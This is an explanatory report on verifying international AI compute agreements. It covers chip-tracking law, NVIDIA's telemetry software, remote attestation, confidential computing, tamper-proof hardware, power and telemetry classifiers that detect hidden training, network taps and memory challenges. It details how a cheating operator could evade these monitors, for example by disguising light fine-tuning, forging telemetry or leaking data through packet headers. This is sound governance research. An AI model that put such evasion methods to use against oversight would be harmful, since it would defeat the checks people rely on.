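The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some mechanism for detecting diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. That made it likely to become law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill or released its final text.

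The Act may not lead to delay checks. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, though the department could still make inspections unpredictable.

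NVIDIA has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers to send telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud service. Installation was optional when Jacobs pointed out, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, that operators with something to hide could decline. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) based outside the US. It said the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of chips and no total number of GPUs in use. Without that total, nobody can work out what share the software covers.

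TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official said in 2025 that the software would estimate location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's description of the released service explains inventory, health checks and attestation, but not how the service measures location. The service can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips involved in the $160 million smuggling case.

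A location check based on reply delay requires only the chip's identity and the time of its reply, but Fleet Intelligence also collects readings on power, temperature and how heavily the customer uses each chip.

The chip industry's main objection to the Act is that its tracking requirements may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It adds that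 trade associations are asking for proof at global scale while opposing the law that would put tracking into global use. The prototypes are good evidence that the basic method works, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

Chinese authorities have a different objection. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. It has since published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which can read data but not change the server's settings. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft Act prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

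These replies probably won't satisfy Beijing. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Foster's original plan, which included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. A location check doesn't require a kill switch, but China would still have to trust an American company's software, keys and servers.

### Searching for undeclared sites

A verifier might find a building full of unregistered chips by its electricity supply. Suppose each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 10,000 chips at the example site would then need 15 megawatts, which is a large load, but a factory might use as much. If the owner split the chips between ten buildings, each building would need 1.5 megawatts and would be much harder to pick out.

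Satellite images might show the building that houses the chips, but it could look like an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification.

An auditor may be able to find the building that houses the chips by tracing a random sample of them through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as low in effectiveness on its own, because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company. The records are more useful combined with other evidence. For example, a company that has bought 50,000 chips would need about 75 megawatts on the assumption above. If it leases only 20 megawatts, the auditor should ask where the rest of the chips are.

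Avellar and Grunewald say that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its inspectors concentrated on particular facilities. The agency now draws on a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People have to buy, install and run the chips at a hidden site, and any of them might report it. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which passed the US Senate in 2026 and went to the House, would pay them to do so. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes rewards of 10–30% of the fines that a report leads to, so a $50 million fine would bring the whistleblower $5–15 million. The bill would also bar employers from retaliating and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible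 report.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and could cover claims about anything from chip production to AI models. Baker and colleagues, however, call their effectiveness unclear. The number of people who know about a violation makes a large difference. If each of them has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% with 20 people but only 23% with five. A government could make both figures much lower by picking its most loyal staff and threatening their families.

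Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. For example, they can ask a technician and a manager separately how many racks they installed last month, then compare their answers with the registry. A discrepancy is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove cheating, because honest people also misremember. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

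Intelligence agencies can search for a hidden site without the other country's permission, but Baker and colleagues rate how well this works as unclear too. An agency may be certain that a site exists but unable to show its evidence without exposing an informant. It could still use the information to choose where to request an inspection, and the inspectors could then gather evidence that other countries can examine.

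## Using security features built into the chip

A verifier that has counted the 10,000 chips at the example site still needs to find out what they run. The chips handle the code, weights and data directly, whereas a power meter or network tap gives only indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues therefore think security features inside the chip could give a verifier the clearest view of any technical method. They also consider these features unusually hard to secure, because the same chip must both run the workload and produce the evidence about it.

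### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation uses a signed report from the chip to show which software the chip started up with. It takes five steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip.
2. Each time the chip starts, it checks and measures its own software.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements.
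5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs how this works on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA burns a unique key into fuses on the chip, and only one small security processor can read it. The chip signs its reports with a second key, which it derives from the identities built into the silicon. A chain of certificates leads back to NVIDIA, so a verifier can tell a genuine H100's report from a forged one.

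The second step can combine two techniques. In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece before running it and adds the hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of next piece)

If someone changes any piece of the boot software, the final record changes too, and software that starts later can't restore the expected value. Secure boot keeps out unsigned software, while measured boot lets the verifier see which signed version is running and so detect an old one with a known flaw.

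The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. Without it, the operator could save a good report from January and send it again in March.

A mismatch in the last step may mean cheating, or only that the operator installed an update that isn't on the verifier's list yet. A match is only as reliable as the list. If NVIDIA supplies both the chips and the reference values, a government that distrusts NVIDIA learns little from a match. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce the values together by simulating a compliant start-up in a protected environment that keeps the prover's code private.

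Publishing the software is another way to make reference values checkable. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for a user's phone or laptop. Apple publishes the server software, along with the source code of some security-critical parts, and records the measurements of every release in a public log that it can add to but not edit without detection. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. To run a version that copied users' requests, Apple would have to add that version to the log, where outside researchers could notice it. Users still have to trust the hardware, because Apple designs the chips.

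### What a valid attestation report leaves open

If every chip at the example site sends a valid report and the measurements match an approved inference program, the verifier has good evidence that genuine chips started that program. The verifier doesn't yet know which weights the program loaded, because that usually happens after start-up.

Baker and colleagues propose closing this gap with workload certificates. The chip would sign a statement that a certain model produced a certain output, or that a developer trained a model using certain code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. Making the certificates complete is difficult, because a prover with an unlisted model would want to avoid producing a certificate for it. The chip would therefore have to run certificate-producing firmware at all times, with no way to turn it off. The firmware would also have to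 recognise model weights that a prover had disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

An attestation report describes a chip at only one moment, so a chip that started with the right firmware could later run something else. To detect this, the verifier could send challenges at random times and require quick replies, or use a power meter to check that the chip has not restarted. A counter built into the chip could also record any firmware change.

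Even a complete set of certificates shows only which model ran, not how it behaves. A verifier has to test behaviour separately, though protected hardware could run the test and attach the result to the hash of the weights. An undeclared chip sends no reports, so the verifier still needs the registry.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips

The operator of a server normally controls its main software and can read or change what customers run on it. Confidential computing prevents this. On ordinary processors (CPUs), Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation.

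A GPU can't provide this protection alone, because it receives its code and data from an ordinary processor. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine first agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two then use keys derived from that secret to protect the data passing between them.

A verifier needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how to check both on a server with an Intel processor. The processor signs a report on the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted connection only after both reports pass. The verifier needs the processor's report to know what program is sending work to the GPU, and the GPU's report to know that the program isn't sending customers'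 data to a fake GPU or one that isn't in confidential mode.

In this arrangement, the GPU's protection depends on the processor's. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's security, so NVIDIA's customers also rely on Intel or AMD.

It is less clear whether data is encrypted inside the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, and that the newer B100 encrypts both. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang worked with the still newer B300 and describe GPU memory as protected by access controls, without encryption. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because NVIDIA has published few technical details. Gu and colleagues had to infer what some parts of the H100 do from patents and from messages between the driver and the chip.

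Large models often run on several GPUs at once, which creates another gap. On a B300 server, the operator's software configures the switches that connect the eight GPUs and assigns each customer one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check the processor and the GPUs and see that the links are working, but can't check the operator's switch-control software or the routing tables that determine where the data can go. A verifier would have the same problem, which matters at the example site because the operator is the party the verifier wants to check.

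NVIDIA says its Rubin platform extends confidential computing to a whole rack. Checking dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system is a challenge, according to the abstract of a talk on NVIDIA's attestation system at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

Confidential computing also slows some workloads, mostly because it encrypts traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its speed, inference with standard software settings lost 30–40%, and training lost 10–13%. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% for inference on the B300, and in one test recovered more than half of the loss by changing one setting. In both studies, calculations on the GPU itself ran at almost full speed.

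Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Still, both concluded that much of the slowdown in inference comes from software written for unprotected chips. The slowdown in training looks harder to avoid. At the example site, a 10–13% loss would be equivalent to switching off 1,000 to 1,300 chips.

### The security record of commercial products

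Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". They cite Intel, which counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. One expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. But some products have improved. For example, publicly known ways to bypass secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

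Commercial pressure is part of the problem because extra security can make a chip slower or delay its release. Baker and colleagues report that chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products before customers rely on them.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that broke the attestation of Intel's and AMD's confidential computing products and, through them, that of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about one of these attacks, that such attacks are outside the scope of its products' protections. SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations.

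This position is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It's much less reasonable for a verifier that is checking the provider, since the company at the example site owns the building and could leave its engineers alone with a chip for months. Attestation from current chips is therefore good evidence when the prover might be careless or might cheat only through software. If the prover is willing to tamper with the hardware, the verifier would also need cameras, guards or inspections.

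### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers want to build hardware that resists tampering by its owner. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which places each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a secure processor.

The secure processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can inspect, block, encrypt or sign whatever goes in or out. At the example site, it could hash the weights on their way to the chip and block any model not on the approved list. It could then sign a statement that the chip had run only approved models, without revealing anyone's prompts.

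The enclosure contains sensors that detect tampering. If someone tries to open it, the system erases its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, so the sensors would have to be very reliable.

The rules are software, so the parties to an agreement can change them. The secure processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. For example, seven governments might agree that any five can approve a new rule. To keep every chip up to date, the processor could stop the chip from working unless the owner installs a new update every three months or so.

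An owner might reasonably worry that the other parties will use these updates to impose ever stricter rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. They also want the design to be open source and able to work offline, so that the owner can see exactly what the processor does and sends out.

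This kind of lock could also help with hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues note that chips that need regular approval would soon become useless at a secret site. The lock would also give whoever controls the approvals power over another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to agree before anyone can use that power.

FlexHEG is still a research project. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but uncertain how secure it could be. A prototype then under development was meant to cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple) proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a mature prototype that industry could take over. Protection against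 physical tampering may be the hardest part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop with hardware security researchers, lists tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

### Changing the firmware, the board or the silicon

How soon a verifier could use a new security feature depends on which part of the hardware has to change. These are rough estimates for a manufacturer such as NVIDIA:

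| Change | Time needed | Example | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware or driver | One to two months | Signed records of workloads, using the chip's existing secure boot | Can't repair flaws in the silicon |
| Circuit board | A few months for a small extra controller, longer for larger changes | A controller that hashes the weights sent to the chip | Mostly benefits newly built boards |
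| Silicon | More than two years | A dedicated security module inside the AI chip | Leaves existing chips unchanged |

The controller in the second row could help distinguish training from inference, since training would produce a long stream of new hashes and inference would repeat the hashes of a few models.

O'Gara and colleagues note that some verification features may need only new firmware or drivers. But chips keep part of their start-up code in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, so a flaw there is permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

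A silicon change started at the end of 2026 would reach customers in 2029 at the earliest. An agreement that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to rely on firmware, small additions to boards, or equipment outside the chip.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Suppose a Chinese inspector receives a valid attestation report from a chip that an American company designed. The inspector has to consider whether the designer left a hidden way to produce false reports. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

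In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals could overcome this problem with an open design. Experts from each country would review the secure processor and its software, and the designers would have to justify every choice. The work could build on open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

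Aarne and Petrie accept that a review might miss something subtle, and mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design a new system together if one of them is too suspicious to accept an existing design, so that each side can question the other's choices as they are made.

The inspectors would then have to check that the factory built what the designers published. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove the layers, scan each one with an electron microscope and compare the circuit with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, though inspectors could save time by scanning only the security module. If 1% of the chips had been tampered with, a sample of 300, as in the registry checks, would probably reveal it, but at $30,000 per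 chip this would destroy $9 million worth of hardware. A small, separate security processor would be much cheaper to sample.

Sampling helps only if some chips differ from the rest. If the flaw is in the design, every chip has it, and scanning another 300 won't help an inspector who failed to recognise it in the first one.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects the idea of a mutually trusted chip for this reason. It describes proving that advanced silicon is free of supply-chain attacks as an unsolved problem. It proposes that each government treat any processor made abroad as untrusted, even after inspection. The draft also questions whether governments will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or even the vendors' own.

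Nuclear arms control offers some support for this view. Researchers have worked for decades on devices that could confirm that a warhead is genuine without showing inspectors its design, and they have repeatedly faced the question of how both sides could trust the electronics. A team at Princeton University built one prototype around a type of processor from the 1970s, partly because nobody making such a chip then would have had a reason to sabotage it for this purpose. Using an old processor works for a simple radiation measurement, but it isn't an option for AI chips, which have billions of transistors.

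An open review would make a hidden flaw harder to insert and more likely to be found. That may well be enough for a company and its regulator. But between rival states, a flaw that one side discovered and kept secret could make years of attestation reports worthless, and the other side might never find out.

Aarne and Petrie also propose a design that requires less trust. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to falsify the result. They suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%. The part that compares the outputs would still need a protective enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps made of several nested shells from different countries.

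The working draft also uses redundancy, but in monitors outside the AI chip. Each side trusts only the results from processors it made itself.

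## Monitoring a data centre from outside the chips

Every AI chip draws power, exchanges data over cables and keeps data in memory. A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's own reports can check all three with equipment outside the chip. Operators could add most of this equipment to existing data centres without waiting years for new chips.

### Why training leaves a trace

For each token, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it, and uses correspondingly more energy. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period, but can only reduce the total by doing less training.

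The pattern of a chip's power draw over time is more informative than a high reading alone, because inference can keep a chip just as busy as training. In each training step, the chip does a great deal of arithmetic during the forward and backward passes, then mostly moves numbers in and out of memory during the optimizer update, so its power draw dips briefly before the next step begins. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update, so it doesn't produce this pattern.

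Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, showed why a simple threshold isn't enough to detect training. They measured how much arithmetic a chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory, across 286 non-training workloads. About 35% of these fell within the range typical of training.

### Recognising training from telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari instead looked for patterns in telemetry. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. These covered how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. The readings contain no weights, prompts or training data, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

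Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop model to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, for 185. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that estimates from a stretch of telemetry how likely the chip was to be training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't learned from. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. These results used 30 seconds of telemetry at a time, but 5 seconds worked almost as well.

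Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 kinds of disguised training. After each round, they added the new disguises to its examples. The classifier caught every disguise it had examples of. When they withheld one kind of disguise at a time and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 92%. When the training used several chips at once, as any large training run must, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

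The classifier did much worse on the hardest cases. Someone who knew how it worked could disguise light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model, so that even the improved version caught just 43% of it. Before the improvements, the detection rate for one such disguise was 6%. A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, but a prover may refuse to run a foreign government's secret software in its data centre. The two sides would have to settle this before they could use the method.

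These tests used single servers with up to eight GPUs, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights. They expect training across many servers to be at least as distinctive, because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this.

The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider that monitors its customers controls the servers, so it can usually trust the telemetry. At the example site, the company being checked controls the servers and could send the verifier false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would need to protect the readings from alteration, sign them, and prove that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. The verifier would then again rely on the chip's own security features.

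A separate power meter can help reveal disguised workloads. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a cheap smart plug. The two rose and fell together for ordinary workloads. Some ways of disguising a workload made the rest of the computer work harder, which the plug recorded but the GPU's telemetry did not.

### False flags on 100,000 chips

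A cluster of 100,000 chips would be ten times the size of the example site. If nobody were training anything on it, checking every chip once would produce about 3,060 false flags at a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The rate appears to apply to each 30-second stretch of telemetry, so a verifier that checked continuously would get nearly 9 million false flags a day.

Suppose 100 of the chips are training. One check of the whole cluster would flag about 99 of them, along with 3,057 chips that are not training, so only 3% of the flags would be correct.

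The verifier could act only on chips that it flags three times in a row. This would reduce the 3,060 false flags to about three if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a harmless workload that resembles training for 30 seconds will often keep resembling it for an hour. The verifier could also require a higher probability before it flags a chip, but it would then miss more real training.

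The rate at a given site could be higher or lower than 3%. Rahman and Tajdari's test data included cryptocurrency mining, which an AI data centre is unlikely to run, but left out services that answer many users at once, which it almost certainly runs. The two sides would need to measure the rate on the site's normal workloads before using the classifier. Even then, a flag is far too weak to support an accusation and is best treated as a reason to examine a chip's records.

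### A probe that the verifier owns

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, so their measurements did not depend on the operator's software. The probe measured changes in current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

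Such fast sampling may be unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 measurements a second, accuracy was still about 95%. Most of the useful information is at low frequencies, so a cheaper probe might work nearly as well.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. For three of them, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training even without examples of that disguise. For the fourth, which again involved light fine-tuning, it caught 48–88%. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule to catch this disguise, and it caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to tune it.

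The disguises slowed the prover's training by 28–69%. At the upper end, a training run would take more than three times as long.

This evidence has two important gaps. All the recordings came from one chip, so nobody knows yet how well the classifier would work on another. The inference recordings also covered only the first stage, in which the model reads the prompt and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip mostly waits for memory, and its current looks different. A chatbot service does a lot of this writing, so the 97% may not apply to the example site.

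*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes a slightly different version of this second stage, which tests whether a chip's current matches a workload that the prover has declared. The verifier first records every declared workload, then flags anything that doesn't match. Across five runs of answer-writing on four days, the check wrongly flagged 5 of 850 stretches of data, each at the start of a run. In the two runs that weren't part of the reference recordings, the false-positive rate was 0.6%. At that rate, each check of 100,000 chips would produce 600 false flags.

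This approach could detect an undeclared workload even if it isn't training. But when the reference covered all the declared workloads, they scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. These ranges overlap, so no threshold could separate them perfectly.

With either kind of probe, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip or the operator's software, but it does have to trust that the probe stays where its inspectors put it. That probably requires continuous monitoring on site. The prover's concern is that detailed power measurements can reveal more than the type of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers used physical signals to reconstruct the design and weights of AI models. The two sides might therefore agree to process the measurements inside the data centre and release only the classifier's result.

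### Network taps, step by step

Power measurements can suggest that a chip is running inference, but they can't show which answers it gave. Those answers leave the building through cables. Cankaya and colleagues describe roughly this procedure for taps on a data centre's outside links:

1. The tap gathers passing data packets into groups and hashes the contents of each group.
2. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the packets and notes which requests and answers each hash covers.
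3. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which hashes it again and replays the computation.

If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A failed replay is harder to interpret because either a false record or a technical fault could cause it.

The prover and the verifier have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. One hash per packet would require the verifier to store an enormous number of hashes, while one hash per month would mean replaying a month of work for a single challenge. If they choose 150 packets, and the model gives one answer of 120 packets followed by another of 70, the first hash would cover all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second, so the prover would have to hand over both answers to explain it.

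Hashing packets in very small groups would also endanger customers' privacy. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialised chip could recover almost any message shorter than seven tokens from its hash by guessing possible texts for a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time would make this impractical.

The prover would have to store a lot of data, but could afford to. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They describe the data estimate as a pessimistic upper bound, since it assumes that each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging and that nobody compresses the data.

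### How each side checks the tap

The tap processes the prover's confidential traffic on behalf of the verifier, so the prover needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter makes this possible. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light from one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

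A splitter on the tap's output gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover calculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that they match the copy. A malicious tap might still hide information in the timing of its messages, so the prover passes them through its own device, which sends them on at a fixed rate. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the prover's device hasn't changed the hashes. Each side relies only on its own processors, and the shared parts are simple enough for both to inspect.

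The verifier, by contrast, worries that the prover will hide a secret workload's results in ordinary traffic. Each packet has a header with technical details such as the packet's destination. The sender can choose some of these details freely and could hide data in them, so the tap replaces them. Some of the replacements must be random for security reasons, and whoever picked them could use them to send messages. Both sides therefore choose random numbers, commit to them, and then reveal and combine them. As long as one side chose its numbers at random, the other can't control the result.

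The tap can't rewrite the model's answers in this way without changing what customers receive. Replay usually tolerates small numerical differences, so the answers can vary somewhat and still pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, 200,000 busy GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second through this variation, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect exact replay to prevent most of this leakage.

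Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Much of the underlying technology is already in use, though. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. The least tested part is the cross-checking between two hostile parties. For example, it isn't clear how a verifier's processor could reliably raise an alarm if the prover controls the building around it.

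### Which cables are practical to tap

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares the possible locations.

| Cables | What they carry | Practicality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the outside world | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | Best starting point, since there are few cables and relatively little traffic |
| Storage network | Training data and saved weights | Possible on optical fibre, probably by random sampling |
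| Compute network between racks | Gradients and other intermediate results | Possible on optical fibre, probably by random sampling |
| Copper cables within a rack | The same kinds of data, passing between neighbouring chips | Costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation |

Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps on the internal networks about 0.2–1.5%. For a $1 billion data centre, that is under $100,000 for the outside links and $2–15 million for the internal networks. The estimate for the outside links assumes that their total traffic is at most 100 times the expected customer traffic. The working draft lists the actual make-up of this traffic as an open question.

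Copper cables are difficult to monitor because a splitter works only on light. A tap on a copper cable has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, which adds delay. The alternative is for the maker of the network switch to build in a way to copy the data.

A splitter diverts some of the light from a fibre link, and at high speeds the receiver may not have much to spare. Cankaya considers it unresolved whether the signal would need amplifying after the split. Amodo is investigating whether splitters work under realistic conditions on links that carry 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. According to the working draft, the answer will determine whether taps on internal networks could be ready soon and at a reasonable cost.

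An internal tap also misses traffic that doesn't pass through it, so taps between racks record nothing about a workload that stays within one rack.

The working draft suggests monitoring inference by dividing the site into units of a few hundred chips and tapping every link into and out of each unit. The fastest traffic would then stay inside a unit, and the taps would only have to handle requests, answers and files. A large training run needs far more chips, so it would require either a much larger unit or taps on the fast internal cables.

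A simpler option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. This would hamper training much more than inference, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and Amodo has built a prototype for individual server trays. A limit can make large-scale training impractical without recording anyone's data. But it doesn't show which model the chips are running, so the example site would still need another way to check that the model is on its approved list.

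Because one unmonitored cable would defeat the taps, the verifier would also need inspectors or sensors to look for hidden cables and radio signals. The working draft describes keeping hidden communication below about a kilobit per second as more realistic than eliminating it. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, although a short message could still get through.

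### Memory challenges

A network tap records data on the move. The verifier may also want to know what a machine is storing, for example to make sure that it isn't keeping an undeclared model between two approved jobs. A memory challenge can check this by leaving no room for anything else:

1. The prover stops its workloads.
2. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, which nobody can predict or compress.
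3. The verifier asks for the data at randomly chosen positions and times each answer.
4. If every answer is correct and fast enough, the memory almost certainly holds the random data and very little else.

An undeclared model would leave too little room for all the random data, so the machine would have to fetch the missing parts from somewhere else, which takes longer. The working draft gives about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for reading a server's own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for fetching data from another machine over a fast network. A very fast disk takes about 3 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, response times vary randomly by roughly a tenth of the extra delay from using another machine, so the verifier should be able to detect that delay.

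Finding a large model doesn't take many questions. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes of it, or 11%, at two bytes per weight. If the machine has kept such a model, 40 random questions have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one missing position.

The verifier has to provide the random data and the clock, since a prover that controlled either could fake the result. The verifier also has to know how much memory the machine has, because an extra memory module would make the test useless. The prover faces less risk of a data leak, because its own data is no longer in memory when the questions start.

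The same procedure can prove that a machine has been wiped, but wiping everything is slow. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes initial experiments with H200s. For a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, it gives a wipe time of about 24 hours, mostly because the disks are slow. Amodo estimates that wiping one GB200 server tray without the disks would take about 43 minutes.

A full wipe every week would therefore take up a seventh of the machine's time, while a weekly wipe without the disks would take only 0.4%. But with the faster wipe, a prover could hide a model on disk unless the operator removes the disks or the verifier checks them another way. So full wipes may make more sense on rare occasions, such as when an agreement takes effect or when chips move from an unmonitored site to a monitored one.

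The timing test hasn't yet been proved in a data centre. According to the working draft, there is no known demonstration of a network probe distinguishing memory in one server from memory in another. In most earlier experiments, the probe was very close to the memory it tested. A verifier might therefore need a probe for each server, which would cost more than adapting a few network taps. Alternatively, the verifier could physically disconnect the server from other machines during the test so that it can't fetch the data from them.

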